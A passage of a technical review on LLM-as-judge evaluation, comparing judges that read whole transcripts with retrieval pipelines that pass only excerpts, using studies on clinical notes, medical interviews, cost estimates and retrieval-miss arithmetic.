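All five models reasoned for less time, but only gpt-oss-120b became much less accurate. The models recognized the extract as irrelevant and moved on, and Rodionov and colleagues found no sign that it had confused them. The models mostly changed what they did after reaching a first answer. To test this, the researchers took reasoning that Qwen3-32B had nearly finished, removed the last 64 tokens, and had the model write that part again. Without filler, it ended its reasoning there 21% of the time. With 16,000 tokens of filler in the input, it ended 46% of the time and used words like "wait" and "but" about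 half as often. The model checked its work less even though it was continuing the same reasoning.

On a set of olympiad math problems, the loss was mostly on problems of medium or high difficulty. This suggests that filler would do little harm to judgments on a criterion such as "asks when the symptoms began" and more to judgments on one that needs a calculation, like the pack-year total. Asking for more effort in the prompt was an unreliable fix, recovering part of the loss for Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B but none for gpt-oss-120b.

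All of this filler was plainly irrelevant, so removing it lost no evidence. In a real interview, a person or model has to identify the filler, and turn 6 of the tobacco interview looks a lot like filler. The experiments therefore measure how much a judge could gain from a perfect retrieval step, and that gain seems to be small for the best recent models.

### Listing the evidence before answering

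A model may do better if it lists the evidence before it answers, even when the input is short. Reddy and Challaram (2026), in *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory*, studied this using a memory of numbered facts, some of which contradict earlier ones. The correct answer to each question is the matching fact with the highest number, which is the newest. A keyword search fetched ten passages for each question, and GPT-4o-mini used them in one of two ways. In the direct version, the model read the passages and gave the answer in a single call. In the staged version, the model listed every fact that matched the question, and a line of code chose the newest.

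The table gives percent accuracy on 100 questions per memory size. The last column shows the staged version's accuracy when the search fetched chunks of about 4,096 characters instead of single facts.

| Memory size (tokens) | Direct | Staged | Staged, larger chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 63 | 71 | 87 |
| 32,000 | 70 | 78 | 84 |
| 64,000 | 75 | 81 | 79 |
| 262,000 | 61 | 82 | 73 |

When the record grew from 64,000 to 262,000 tokens, direct answering lost 14 points, while the staged version gained one. Both versions received the same ten passages instead of the full record, so the model's input hardly grew. The experiment compares two ways of reasoning after retrieval and therefore can't show whether retrieval works better than reading the whole record.

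The 14-point loss is also measured from the direct version's best result. That version scored 63% on the smallest memory, only two points more than on the largest. With larger chunks, the staged version's score also fell by 14 points as the memory grew, from 87% to 73%.

The average advantage of the staged version is more convincing, at 10.8 points over all four sizes. Most of it came from making the list. When an LLM chose from the list instead of code, average accuracy was 76%, compared with 78% for code and 67% for direct answering. (The direct version also used a different prompt and a higher temperature, so the list may not deserve all the credit.)

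The advantage disappeared on a second dataset, LongMemEval, which has questions about long chat histories. The staged version answered 26 of 45 correctly and the direct version 29, a difference well within chance. Reddy and Challaram examined the five questions that only the direct version answered correctly. Three needed a yes or no, but the staged version gave a fact. One needed the previous value, and one needed information combined from a period of time. The staged version's fixed rule of taking the newest fact didn't work for any of them. A checklist pipeline would have a similar problem if it applied one rule to criteria that need one event, several events or none.

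### Omissions in clinical notes

Fox and colleagues found a stronger benefit from working in stages. They gave each judge the transcript of a medical consultation and a note of the kind that AI scribes draft, and tested whether the judge noticed errors in the note. For this test, they made 495 pairs of notes, each consisting of a correct note and a copy with one error.

Eight simple judge designs gave the flawed note the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was something added or altered, counting ties as half. For omissions, they did so in only 50% to 63% of pairs, where 50% is chance. An omission, unlike a false statement, leaves nothing in the note for the judge to compare with the transcript. Changing the wording, asking eight times, and letting an optimizer rewrite the prompt all failed to produce a usable detector under the original settings, which didn't allow the judge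 to reason before answering.

The researchers addressed this by splitting the search for omissions into a pipeline of checks. One call lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, another removes weak entries and grades how serious each fact is, and further calls check whether each fact appears in the note. The pipeline flags the note if a critical fact is absent. The researchers also used a single prompt to have the model list and check the facts in one call, with plenty of room to reason.

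| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Correct notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight simple judges | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Listing and checking in one call | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Both methods beat the simple judge by a wide margin, although they still missed most of the omissions. The single call caught significantly more than the pipeline at about a tenth of the cost, so working in stages helped even without separate calls, but the benefit did depend on letting the model reason. On a smaller set of notes, the same prompt without reasoning flagged 10.3% of notes with omissions and 9.6% of correct ones, so it barely distinguished between them.

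This pipeline checks every fact against the complete note, so it never omits the passage that might contain the fact, unlike the pipelines that lost accuracy on medical interviews.

Judges may also have less trouble with omissions when they grade transcripts against a checklist, because a criterion like "asks when the symptoms began" already specifies what to look for. Fox and colleagues had to generate a list of things to look for because their simple judges faced an open question about whether anything was missing.

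### Fetching evidence or receiving all of it

*Not Until the Evidence Says So* (Bi, Wang and Ma, 2026) is the closest thing to a direct test of selective reading. It uses case files built from reports on aviation, rail, maritime and other accidents, with a median of 115 pieces of evidence. The model starts with a few items and a list of titles, and can request up to 12 more items at a time. It then closes the case by stating a cause, or leaves it open and explains what is missing.

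On the 20 longest files, the researchers also tried giving the model the whole file in the first message. Of the cases that should have been closed, their trained nine-billion-parameter model closed 93% when it fetched its own evidence and 61% when it received the whole file.

That is a large gap, but 18 of the 20 cases should be closed, and a model that closed every case would score 100% on this measure. The untrained model did close every case when it received the whole file. On the two cases that should stay open, the trained model was right a third of the time in both conditions. It had also learned the task by fetching evidence, so receiving a complete file was unfamiliar, and the two conditions used different prompts and length limits. In 6 of its 60 runs with the whole file, the model left out the required verdict, and these runs were counted as wrong. Counting all six as correct decisions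 to close would raise the rate to about 72%, so missing verdicts explain only part of the gap.

The model explained the cases better when it was given the whole file. An LLM judge compared its explanations with the official findings and found a full match on the main cause in 16 of 56 answers, against 8 of 60 when the model fetched its own evidence. Bi and colleagues attribute the difference to how little the model read when it did the fetching. In files with more than about 100 items, an earlier version of the model fetched only 30 to 40. Selective reading thus made the model more likely to reach a verdict but less likely to have the right reason for it. On 16 medium-length files, the comparison showed no clear difference between the two conditions.

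### The ordering agent

A judge of multi-turn conversations can also fail for reasons unrelated to how much it reads. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one batch of test conversations, human review confirmed nine recurring problems, and the automatic quality gate had caught two of them. In another batch, human review confirmed 23 defects, and the gate had caught none. Many of the missed problems involved several turns, such as an item the customer never ordered appearing in the cart.

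Conversation length is a weak explanation for the judge's failure, because the customers took only five to nine turns and the judge may not have received all of them. In its setup, the paper describes the judge as scoring the transcript, but in its discussion it describes the judge as scoring the final response of a turn. If the judge received only the final response, this was a case of context loss, and it counts against judging from excerpts.

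Neither possibility explains why the gate caught nothing in the second batch, because the gate did not use the judge's scores. It failed a conversation only when the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, and 114 of those notes concerned the cart or order confirmation. The rubric had no category for such problems, so the judge scored 113 of the 114 under "brand voice", and none of them reached the gate. These figures most directly support improving the rubric and having the gate use it, since shorter inputs would have changed nothing.

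### What a person can check

The best reason to use a pipeline may be that selected passages are easier to audit than a whole transcript. The judging step receives only those passages, so a reviewer can read exactly the same material. With a single-pass judge, the reviewer can't rely on the quoted passages in this way, because the judge can quote one passage and base its decision on another.

Finding the evidence first has practical value for reviewers of clinical notes. When the pipeline flags a note, it gives the missing fact, a severity grade and a quotation from the transcript. The single call gives only a score below ten, so the reviewer still has to find the problem. A physician reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best simple judge had disagreed, without knowing which conclusion came from which judge, and agreed with the pipeline on all ten. However, the physician was one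 of the paper's authors, and ten selected disagreements are a small sample.

Reading the excerpts helps a reviewer catch a wrong inference but not a missing passage. A reviewer who saw only turns 3, 4 and 9 of the tobacco interview would probably accept the false fail. To discover the mistake, the reviewer would have to read the transcript, which the excerpts were meant to make unnecessary.

### The cost of twenty criteria

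The cost of a pipeline includes what the first step reads as well as the little that the second step reads. This example uses a transcript of 12,000 tokens, a checklist of 20 criteria, and excerpts of 600 tokens for each criterion. Many providers offer caching, which stores the processed transcript so that later calls starting with the same text cost less. The example assumes that reading a cached token costs a tenth of the normal price, although actual discounts vary.

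The table gives the cost in units of one normally priced input token. It leaves out the instructions and verdicts, which are short in every design, and the small cost of building a search index.

| Design | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|
| Single pass, all criteria in one call | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Single pass, one call per criterion | 240,000 | 34,800 |
| Pipeline, LLM rereads the transcript for each criterion | 252,000 | 46,800 |
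| Pipeline, LLM selects passages for all criteria in one call | 24,000 | 24,000 |
| Pipeline, search index | 12,000 | 12,000 |

With one call per criterion, the single pass reads the transcript 20 times, for a total of 20 × 12,000 = 240,000. With caching, the first reading is at full price and the other 19 cost 1,200 each, so the total is 12,000 + 19 × 1,200 = 34,800. A pipeline whose first step rereads the transcript for every criterion has these same costs and adds 20 × 600 = 12,000 for the second step. If both designs use the same model, this pipeline always costs more, here by 5% without caching and 34% with it.

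The difference grows if the first step copies out the passages instead of listing turn numbers, because providers charge more for output tokens than for input tokens. If output costs five times as much as input, copying 12,000 tokens of passages would add 60,000 units. The pipeline would then cost 106,800 units with caching, about three times as much as the single pass.

Using a cheaper model for the first step lowers the pipeline's cost. If its price is a tenth of the judge's, the pipeline costs 24,000 + 12,000 = 36,000 without caching, which is far below 240,000 but slightly above the single pass with caching. With caching, the pipeline costs 3,480 + 12,000 = 15,480, less than half as much as the cached single pass. However, the cheaper model may miss more evidence.

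Putting all 20 criteria into one call is as cheap as using a search index, but it may lower accuracy. When Rodionov and colleagues gave models two unrelated problems in the same prompt, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy on the science questions fell from 78.3% to 64.0%. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy barely changed on those questions but fell nearly 16 points on the olympiad problems. The loss might be smaller for criteria about the same transcript, since they have more in common than two unrelated problems.

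Retrieval saves the most on long records, provided that the search is cheap. For a 102,000-token conversation, like the longer ones in *Beyond the Context Window*, a single call for all 20 criteria would cost 102,000 units, and one call per criterion would cost about 296,000 even with caching. A pipeline with a search index would still cost about 12,000, because the excerpts stay the same size however long the conversation gets.

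## What a judge loses when it sees only excerpts

Context loss can lead a judge to the wrong verdict even when the retrieval step has found every passage on the topic, because the judge doesn't see the surrounding text, which affects what those passages mean.

Context loss can't be sharply distinguished from a retrieval miss, because any remark that changes the verdict is in some sense a passage the judge needed, whatever its topic. In the examples below, the retrieval step finds every turn about smoking and leaves out the rest.

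### When the first step finds every turn about smoking

Under the strict standard, the criterion "asks how long the patient has smoked" requires the student to ask. In the tobacco interview, the student never does. The student asks about coughing up blood in turn 5, and the patient volunteers in turn 6 that he has smoked for thirty years. The retrieval step leaves out turn 5 because the question isn't about smoking. The judge sees the patient give a duration and the student use it in a total, so it may well assume that the student asked, which would result in a false pass.

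The excerpts can also omit a later correction. Suppose that in turn 8 the patient asks how soon he can have the X-ray and adds, "Sorry, I said ten before, it's more like twenty." The correct total is then 20 × 30 / 20 = 30 pack-years, so the student's figure of fifteen is wrong and the student fails the pack-year criterion. But the correction mentions neither cigarettes nor smoking. A judge that sees only the smoking turns will calculate 10 × 30 / 20 = 15 and pass the student.

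Pronouns cause a similar problem. Suppose the student asks in turn 5 whether the patient still works as a welder, and he replies, "I've been at it for thirty years, and everyone there smokes." The first step selects the reply because it mentions smoking. Without the question, "it" seems to mean smoking, so the judge again arrives at fifteen pack-years, although the patient never said how long he had smoked.

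Some criteria depend on the order of events, such as "takes a smoking history before proposing any tests". The student meets this criterion by asking about smoking before proposing the X-ray in turn 7. A judge that sees only the smoking turns can't verify this, because it doesn't see when the X-ray was proposed. Adding turn 7 may not be enough. A search index usually ranks passages by similarity to the query, and if the pipeline passes them on in that order without turn numbers, the judge can't tell which came first.

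The last example of what a judge can lose is proof that something never happened. None of the turns about smoking blames the patient for his habit, but the student could have said "you've only yourself to blame" while proposing the X-ray. An empty search result would prove that the transcript contained no blame if the search were certain to find any. But many search indexes return a fixed number of passages however poor the match, so the result is never empty. The judge then can't tell whether there was no blame to find or the search missed it.

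A judge needs the full transcript to prove an absence, but it can still fail when it has one. Fox and colleagues found that judges given the full transcript and the full note performed near chance on omissions. They point to a possible cause that AbsenceBench, an earlier benchmark, proposed for the same weakness outside medicine. A language model uses a mechanism called attention to look up relevant parts of its input, and missing text gives it nothing to look up. In another study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, so the weakness may be specific to models.

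Medical interviews may pose the same difficulty. Geathers and colleagues found that all four models were relatively poor at scoring some items, even with the whole transcript. One was "minimizes jargon", which a student satisfies mainly by not saying certain things.

### How much information the excerpts lose

Information theory gives a way to measure the loss. Let Y be the correct verdict and, as before, T the transcript and E the spans that the first step selects from it. The mutual information I(Y; T) is the amount, in bits, by which knowing T reduces uncertainty about Y. Processing a text cannot add information about the verdict, a result known as the data processing inequality:

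I(Y; T) ≥ I(Y; E)

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, use this inequality to compare a single model with a group of models that pass messages to each other. They also prove the matching result for error rates. Their proof uses the same reasoning that favors an ideal single-pass judge over an ideal pipeline, which is that a judge with T can work out E.

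The difference between the two sides of the inequality is I(Y; T | E), the information about the verdict that the transcript would still give someone who had already read the spans. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) cites a theorem by Ao and colleagues in which this quantity is exactly the performance lost by passing on a message instead of the full text. The theorem applies to an ideal judge that gives a probability for each verdict and is scored by log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. By that measure, an ideal judge does as well with the spans as with the full transcript only if the spans keep everything that bears on the verdict.

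For example, imagine many interviews that all produce the same smoking excerpts, with the student's total apparently correct. In one interview out of ten, a correction elsewhere makes the total wrong. An ideal judge with the full transcripts makes no errors. With the excerpts, the best it can do is answer "met" every time, which is wrong in 10% of cases. The lost information is the uncertainty in a 90:10 split:

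−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits per interview

Losing context hurts accuracy slightly less than it hurts log loss. If a hesitant reply in the discarded text would have lowered the probability of "met" from 95% to 70%, the judge has lost information, but it would answer "met" either way, so its accuracy doesn't change.

A short excerpt can also contain everything the judge needs. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) require a judge to tell two texts apart only if they deserve different verdicts. The pack-year total is the same whether the patient's cough lasted six weeks or nine, so the excerpt can leave out turn 2 without affecting the verdict on that criterion.

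### Why a real judge can still improve

The inequality compares ideal judges, which use everything in their input. Tran and Kiela treat a real model as reading a degraded copy of the full text. The full text must contain at least as much information about the answer as either the degraded copy or the excerpts, but the inequality does not rank those two. If the model uses a long transcript badly enough, it may learn more from the excerpts. *PACE* (2026), another study of multi-agent systems, accordingly limits the single model's advantage to cases where its reasoning does not get worse as the input grows and both systems have the same reasoning budget.

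*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) defines information relative to what a reader can compute. In one of its examples, an encrypted message contains a lot of information about an opponent's plans by the classical definition, but a reader who can't break the code learns nothing from it. Decrypting the message adds no information in the classical sense, but it creates information the reader can use. *Data Checklist* (2024) applies the same reasoning to machine learning, where a model may learn more easily from embeddings than from the raw word sequences they represent. A retrieval step could likewise help a judge by making the evidence easier to use.

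The effect of switching to excerpts therefore has two parts:

change in error = errors added by lost information − errors avoided by a shorter input

Anchan and Sen call these two losses the handoff tax and the attention tax. They measured the effect of length on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, using 100 arithmetic word problems. The model attempted each problem twice at each of five input lengths, with the input padded with prose that contained no digits. It gave the wrong number 5.5% of the time at about 100 tokens and 6.0% of the time at 63,000 tokens, a difference that chance could easily explain.

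The instructions at the top of the prompt also asked for a final line in a set format. With the longest input, the model left out that line in 51 responses, a quarter of the total, though the number was still right in 47 of them. If either mistake counts as a failure, the error rate rose from 5.5% to 29.5%.

These figures can illustrate how the balance could favor either excerpts or full text. Suppose a judge has the same error rates, and switching to excerpts adds four errors per 100 verdicts through lost context. Anchan and Sen measured the effects of length, but the four added errors are an assumption.

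| Errors per 100 verdicts | Wrong answers only | Wrong answers or missing final line |
|---|---|---|
| With the full input | 6.0 | 29.5 |
| Avoided by a shorter input | 0.5 | 24.0 |
| Added by lost information | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| With excerpts | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Change | +3.5 | −20.0 |

In the first case, the excerpts make the judge worse, because the length of the full text barely affected its performance. In the second, they make it much better, but only because the model kept losing track of an instruction. Anchan and Sen expect that repeating the instruction next to the question would reduce this problem, and this would not discard any evidence.

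A judge can be more accurate with excerpts than with the full transcript only if its accuracy falls as the input gets longer. If accuracy falls steadily, excerpts should give better results beyond a certain length, as long as the accuracy lost to missing information stays the same. In interviews that loss may grow too, since a longer conversation gives people more chances to correct something said earlier.

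Anchan and Sen tested this trade-off by having gpt-oss-20b keep the running balance of a ledger in which each transaction added about 400 tokens. They compared one agent that worked through the whole ledger with a chain of agents that handled five transactions each and passed a note to the next. From separate measurements of the two taxes, they predicted that the chain would outperform the single agent at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, and it did. They estimated that the crossover was at 10 transactions but didn't test ledgers that short.

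Some ledger entries refer to an earlier entry only by an identifier, much as "it" in an interview refers to something said earlier. The ledger's rules determine which earlier amounts a later entry may need, so an agent can plan its note around them. In an interview, a first step has no such rules for identifying which remarks will affect the meaning of a turn about smoking.

Tran and Kiela's experiments suggest that irrelevant text is a weaker reason to divide the work than corrupted text. They compared a single model with a sequence of workers on questions that require linking several facts. With equal reasoning budgets, the single model usually did as well or better. When they replaced 70% of the tokens in both systems' input with random ones, the sequence did better. When they instead added irrelevant sentences on similar topics, the single model stayed ahead, though by less than before.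 The added sentences resemble the rest of a transcript more than random tokens do. But the workers passed on their reasoning instead of selected passages, so the experiments did not test excerpts directly.

### Checking claims against part of a source

Kumar and colleagues measured what a judge loses when it can't see the source text for the work it is judging. In one example, a user asks what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an AI assistant replies that the passages it retrieved don't give enough information. The reply is wrong, because one passage gives a price range per square foot. A judge that saw only the reply found no error in three attempts, but it found the mistake when it also had the passages.

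In a larger test, access to the source document mattered far more than the choice of model. Three models judged 1,100 claims that people had labeled as supported or unsupported by a document, both with and without that document. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the cheapest, and Claude Opus 4.8 cost 10 to 17 times as much. The best balanced accuracy without the document was 0.587, not far above chance, while the worst with it was 0.775.

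Kumar and colleagues compared a judge that had the source with one that had none of it. They also tried giving the judge only part of the source, using 166 answers to questions, 133 of which contained errors that human annotators had marked. In one test, they gave the judge only the three source sentences nearest to each claim in an answer, which together made up 11% of the source. They do not explain how they measured nearness. In another test, they gave the judge everything except those sentences.

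| What the judge received | Share of marked errors found | False complaints per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| Full source | 0.927 | 3.36 |
| Nearest sentences (11%) | 0.908 | 3.73 |
| Everything except those sentences | 0.870 | nearly triple the full-source figure |

Recall alone is a poor measure of what the judge lost. With only 11% of the source, the judge kept 98% of its recall (0.908 / 0.927), but it also kept 94% with only the other 89%, which left out the sentences that were supposed to matter. A judge that flags almost everything as an error will find most of the real errors, and lacking the right evidence seems to have made this judge flag more.

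The false complaints are better evidence that the nearest sentences mattered, since removing them increased false complaints much more than removing everything else did. Still, the judge made slightly more false complaints when it saw only those sentences, 11% of the source, than when it saw the full source, with about 12 extra across 33 error-free answers. The test therefore failed the standard that Kumar and colleagues had set in advance, which allowed no increase. The result comes from one run with one judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and another language model decided whether each complaint matched a marked error.

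They also measured how much harm extra text does, on a partly different set of answers. With only the true source, the judge found 92.3% of the marked errors. Adding two, five or ten irrelevant documents reduced this to 90.3%, 88.7% and 87.3%. Both sides of the balance above were small for this task. Selecting the nearest sentences lowered recall by about two points, and removing ten irrelevant documents would have raised it by about five.

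### Why conversations may need more context

The selection method needed a claim to search with. An assistant had written each answer using the source, so a claim about the cost of a second floor probably resembled the sentence that confirmed or contradicted it. A checklist criterion describes a type of behavior without details of what this patient said, so a search for the pack-year criterion could miss turn 6.

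Claims are also easier to separate from their surroundings. A few sentences from a reference document usually mean much the same when read alone, and who wrote them or what came before rarely matters. In an interview, whether the same words earn credit can depend on who raised the subject, and later turns can change the meaning of earlier ones.

The difference is even greater for criteria about a whole conversation. Judging the flow of an interview could require evidence from almost every turn, much more than a single claim in a typical answer needs. The three nearest sentences might include one awkward exchange from an otherwise smooth interview, and the judge couldn't tell how typical it was. When the model in the autism study had to rely on extracted evidence, its agreement with clinicians fell most on items about the whole session.

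Kumar and colleagues' results vary by task. Selecting evidence didn't help when the judge had to identify errors in summaries of long documents. Its balanced accuracy was 0.692 with the whole document and 0.680 with selected evidence, a difference within chance. In the main comparison on the same task, the document itself barely helped, with balanced accuracy at 0.689 without it and 0.700 with it. The judge seems to have been unable to use such a long document, and selecting passages didn't fix that. Because the judge gained so little from the document, these figures can't show how much context the selection lost.

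### Context that the rubric never mentions

The retrieval step selects text that seems relevant to the criterion, but a judge may benefit from text that its rubric never mentions. Nesterenko, Doronicheva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?*, found a possible example while building a judge to grade answers to questions about recordings. They gave the judge a transcript of the recording, the question, a reference answer and the answer to be graded. They told it to decide whether the two answers meant the same thing, which in principle requires no transcript.

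When the researchers removed the transcript from the judge's input, agreement with human grading fell from 94% to 90%. They concluded that the transcript had made the judge's decisions more stable, even though the rubric did not refer to it.

One of their items suggests how this could happen. A recording included two properties of something, but the reference answer listed only one, and the judge rejected every answer that gave both. A judge needs the transcript to discover that the second property is correct, although having it didn't help in this case, and the researchers had to correct the reference answer themselves.

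The test used only 93 answers, so the drop from 94% to 90% is a difference of three correct verdicts (87 against 84). Even if the two versions of the judge disagreed on only three answers, all three would favor the same version a quarter of the time by chance. The test also removed the whole transcript, so it doesn't show whether a few well-chosen passages would have been enough.

Kumar and colleagues found a small difference in the opposite direction on written questions with a single correct answer. A judge with only the reference answer reached a balanced accuracy of 0.919, compared with about 0.90 when it also had the source. Correct answers in that dataset repeat the reference, which makes them easy to recognize. The speech questions required inferences from the recording, and their correct answers can differ more in wording and detail, which may be why the transcript helped more there.

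## How a missed passage becomes a wrong verdict

A retrieval miss leads to a wrong verdict when the judge assumes that whatever is missing from its excerpts is also missing from the conversation. Huang and colleagues blamed misses for many of their pipeline's errors but did not count them. The damage depends on how many passages a criterion needs, and misses can cause both false fails and false passes.

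### "Not found" and "not done"

Suppose the excerpts for "asks when the symptoms began" contain no such question. Either the student never asked, or the first step missed the question. The second step receives the same text in both cases, so it can only base its verdict on which is more likely.

The share of "not met" verdicts that are wrong depends on how many students ask the question. Suppose that 90 out of 100 students ask it and that the first step finds it 90% of the time. The excerpts then contain the question for 81 interviews. In the other 19, nine students asked and ten didn't, so 47% of "not met" verdicts are wrong. If only 50 students ask, the excerpts lack the question for 55 interviews, and five of those "not met" verdicts, or 9%, are wrong. The same first step is much less useful for a class of strong students. If its recall fell below 89% for the class in which 90 students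 ask, the judge would make fewer errors by answering "met" every time.

Most judges will probably answer "not met" when a criterion requires an action and the excerpts don't show one, so missing the passage that contains the action causes a false fail. If the criterion requires that something did not happen, missing the passage where it happened causes a false pass. For example, if the student says "I'm sure it's nothing serious" in turn 9 of the tobacco interview and the retrieval step leaves that turn out, the judge passes the student on "gives no false reassurance".

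False passes of this kind barely affect accuracy when the fault is rare. If 5 of 100 students give false reassurance and the first step misses one of them, the judge can still be 99% accurate, but it will have missed a fifth of the faults.

Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested how judges respond to gaps in a record. The judges checked answers about which internet standard applied on a given date. The faulty answers cited a document that a newer one had already replaced. Each judge received the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, which were often enough to reveal the replacement. In some conditions, it also received a line from a register of replacements. The researchers had deleted half the register's entries, so it wrongly listed the affected documents as "in force". The table shows how many of the 24 affected faults each judge caught.

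| Judge | Documents only | Documents and incomplete register |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

The judges passed most of the missed answers without flagging a fault. They may simply have believed a false statement, but they also caught fewer faults when the line read "no replacement recorded", which was true. They seem to have taken a missing entry as evidence that nothing had changed, even though they had both documents. In a pipeline, the second step doesn't have the missed passage at all. However, judges might trust a set of excerpts less than a register, because a register is presented as having some authority about what it covers.

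Judges can also err in the other direction. Kumar and colleagues found that a judge complained much more about correct answers when it lacked the sentences that supported them. A search that misses the right passage usually returns something else in its place, which can do further harm. In another of their tests, a plausible but wrong document of the same length as the source raised false complaints from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer.

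In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a judge could search the web before deciding whether an answer was correct. Some of the errors that remained came from searches that went off topic or returned too little evidence. In others, the judge had the evidence and still answered "False", for example because the exact wording wasn't there. Anyone who saw only the verdict could easily mistake the second kind of error for a retrieval miss.

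A verdict such as "not enough evidence" would let the judge avoid guessing, but *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) found that judges of factual claims use such verdicts too rarely, even when their instructions allow them. On a checklist, the judge would also have to give this verdict for every student who didn't ask, because their excerpts look the same as those of a student whose question the retriever missed.

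A wrong verdict can cause further errors if someone acts on it. Kumar and colleagues had a model revise its work using complaints from a judge that had not seen the task's instructions. The share of instructions the work satisfied fell from 84% to 70%. When they told the model to revise without giving it any complaints, the share was 87%. That judge lacked much more than a few passages, but a student given a false fail as feedback could similarly change something that was right.

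### How misses add up

Suppose the first step finds each relevant passage with probability r, and assume for now that misses are independent. If a criterion needs k passages, the first step finds all of them with probability rᵏ. If any one of k passages is enough, it finds at least one with probability 1 − (1 − r)ᵏ.

| Relevant passages | All found, r = 0.9 | At least one found, r = 0.9 | All found, r = 0.8 | At least one found, r = 0.8 |
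|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 81% | 99% | 64% | 96% |
| 3 | 73% | 99.9% | 51% | 99.2% |
| 4 | 66% | 99.99% | 41% | 99.8% |

The pack-year criterion needs turns 4, 6 and 9, so a first step with a recall of 90% would find all its evidence only 73% of the time. If a criterion asks for one expression of empathy and the student gives three, the same first step would find at least one of them 99.9% of the time. The same recall can therefore be excellent for one checklist item and poor for another. To find all three pack-year passages 95% of the time, the first step would need a recall of about 98.3%.

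Misses are often correlated. If a patient uses an unusual word for cigarettes throughout the interview, or the speech recognition is poor, the search could miss several turns for the same reason. Suppose it finds every passage in 80 of 100 interviews but only half of the passages in the other 20. Its average recall is still 0.9, but it finds all three passages in 80 + 20 × 0.5³ = 82.5 interviews, compared with 73 if misses were independent. It finds at least one in 80 + 20 × (1 − 0.5³) = 97.5 interviews, compared with 99.9.

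Clustered misses help with criteria that need every passage, because the misses fall on fewer interviews, but they hurt criteria that need only one, because a search that misses one passage tends to miss the others too. In the extreme case, the search finds either all three passages or none, so the probability of finding all three and the probability of finding at least one are both 90%.

Misses can also be spread more evenly than chance would spread them. If the search never misses more than one of the three passages in an interview, an average recall of 0.9 means that 30% of interviews lack one passage. It then finds all three only 70% of the time, but it always finds at least one. These two extremes set the limits. With a recall of 0.9 for each passage, the chance of finding all three is between 70% and 90%, and the chance of finding at least one is between 90% and 100%. (A limit on the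 number of passages can make things much worse, since a search that returns two turns can never supply three.)

Real searches can do worse than the independent calculation suggests. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) studied retrieval for question answering, not evaluation. They took 750 questions that require linking several facts and asked each one in full and through a simulated conversation that revealed one clue at a time. They then counted the pairs in which every supporting passage was retrieved for both versions. The table gives the share of such pairs for each set of questions, across six retrieval systems and ten language models.

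| Question set | Pairs with every passage retrieved |
|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 46.9% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 39.1% |
| MuSiQue, two steps | 31.7% |
| MuSiQue, three steps | 3.8% |
| MuSiQue, four steps | 0.5% |

The three MuSiQue sets use the same collection of passages, which makes them a reasonable test of the formula. When a question needs two passages, retrieval finds both 31.7% of the time, which implies about a 56% chance of finding each one if misses are independent. The chance of finding every passage would then be 18% for three passages and 10% for four, but the actual figures are far lower. This is probably because the later passages are harder to find. The question often doesn't name their subject, which depends on a fact in an earlier passage. Turn 6 of the tobacco interview is hard to find for a similar reason.

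### Met and unmet criteria in the French study

If misses mostly cause false fails, a pipeline should lose more accuracy when students meet more of the criteria. The French results fit this. Students met 160 of the 179 criteria (89%) in the ordinary transcripts and 108 (60%) in the flawed ones. The four larger models with results for both sets all lost more accuracy on the ordinary transcripts.

The totals alone show that false fails increased for two of these models. With the pipeline, gpt-oss-20b made 55 errors on the ordinary transcripts. Only 19 criteria were unmet, so at most 19 of those errors were false passes and at least 36 were false fails. In a single pass, the model made only 24 errors in total, so the pipeline added at least 12 false fails. By the same reasoning, it added at least four for deepseek-r1-32b.

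Estimating the full effect requires an assumption. Let a be the net accuracy that the pipeline loses on met criteria and b the net accuracy that it gains on unmet ones. If m is the share of criteria that are met, then

loss in accuracy = m × a − (1 − m) × b

For deepseek-r1-32b, the loss was 12.85 points on the ordinary transcripts and 3.35 on the flawed ones. If a and b are the same in both sets, this gives two equations:

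0.894a − 0.106b = 0.1285

0.603a − 0.397b = 0.0335

The solution is a ≈ 0.16 and b ≈ 0.16. These values are inferred from the study's totals, because Huang and colleagues do not report counts of false fails or false passes. The table shows the same calculation for all four models.

| Model | Loss on ordinary transcripts (points) | Loss on flawed transcripts (points) | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
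| deepseek-r1-32b | 12.85 | 3.35 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 17.32 | 4.47 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| qwen3-32b | 4.47 | 3.35 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| gpt-4o | 2.79 | 1.12 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

With the pipeline, deepseek-r1-32b and gpt-oss-20b appear to have gained about as much accuracy on unmet criteria as they lost on met ones. If the pipeline had only made them less reliable, they would have lost accuracy on both. They became more likely to answer "not met", as would happen if retrieval often missed relevant passages. Some of the students they newly failed deserved to pass, and others had wrongly passed before.

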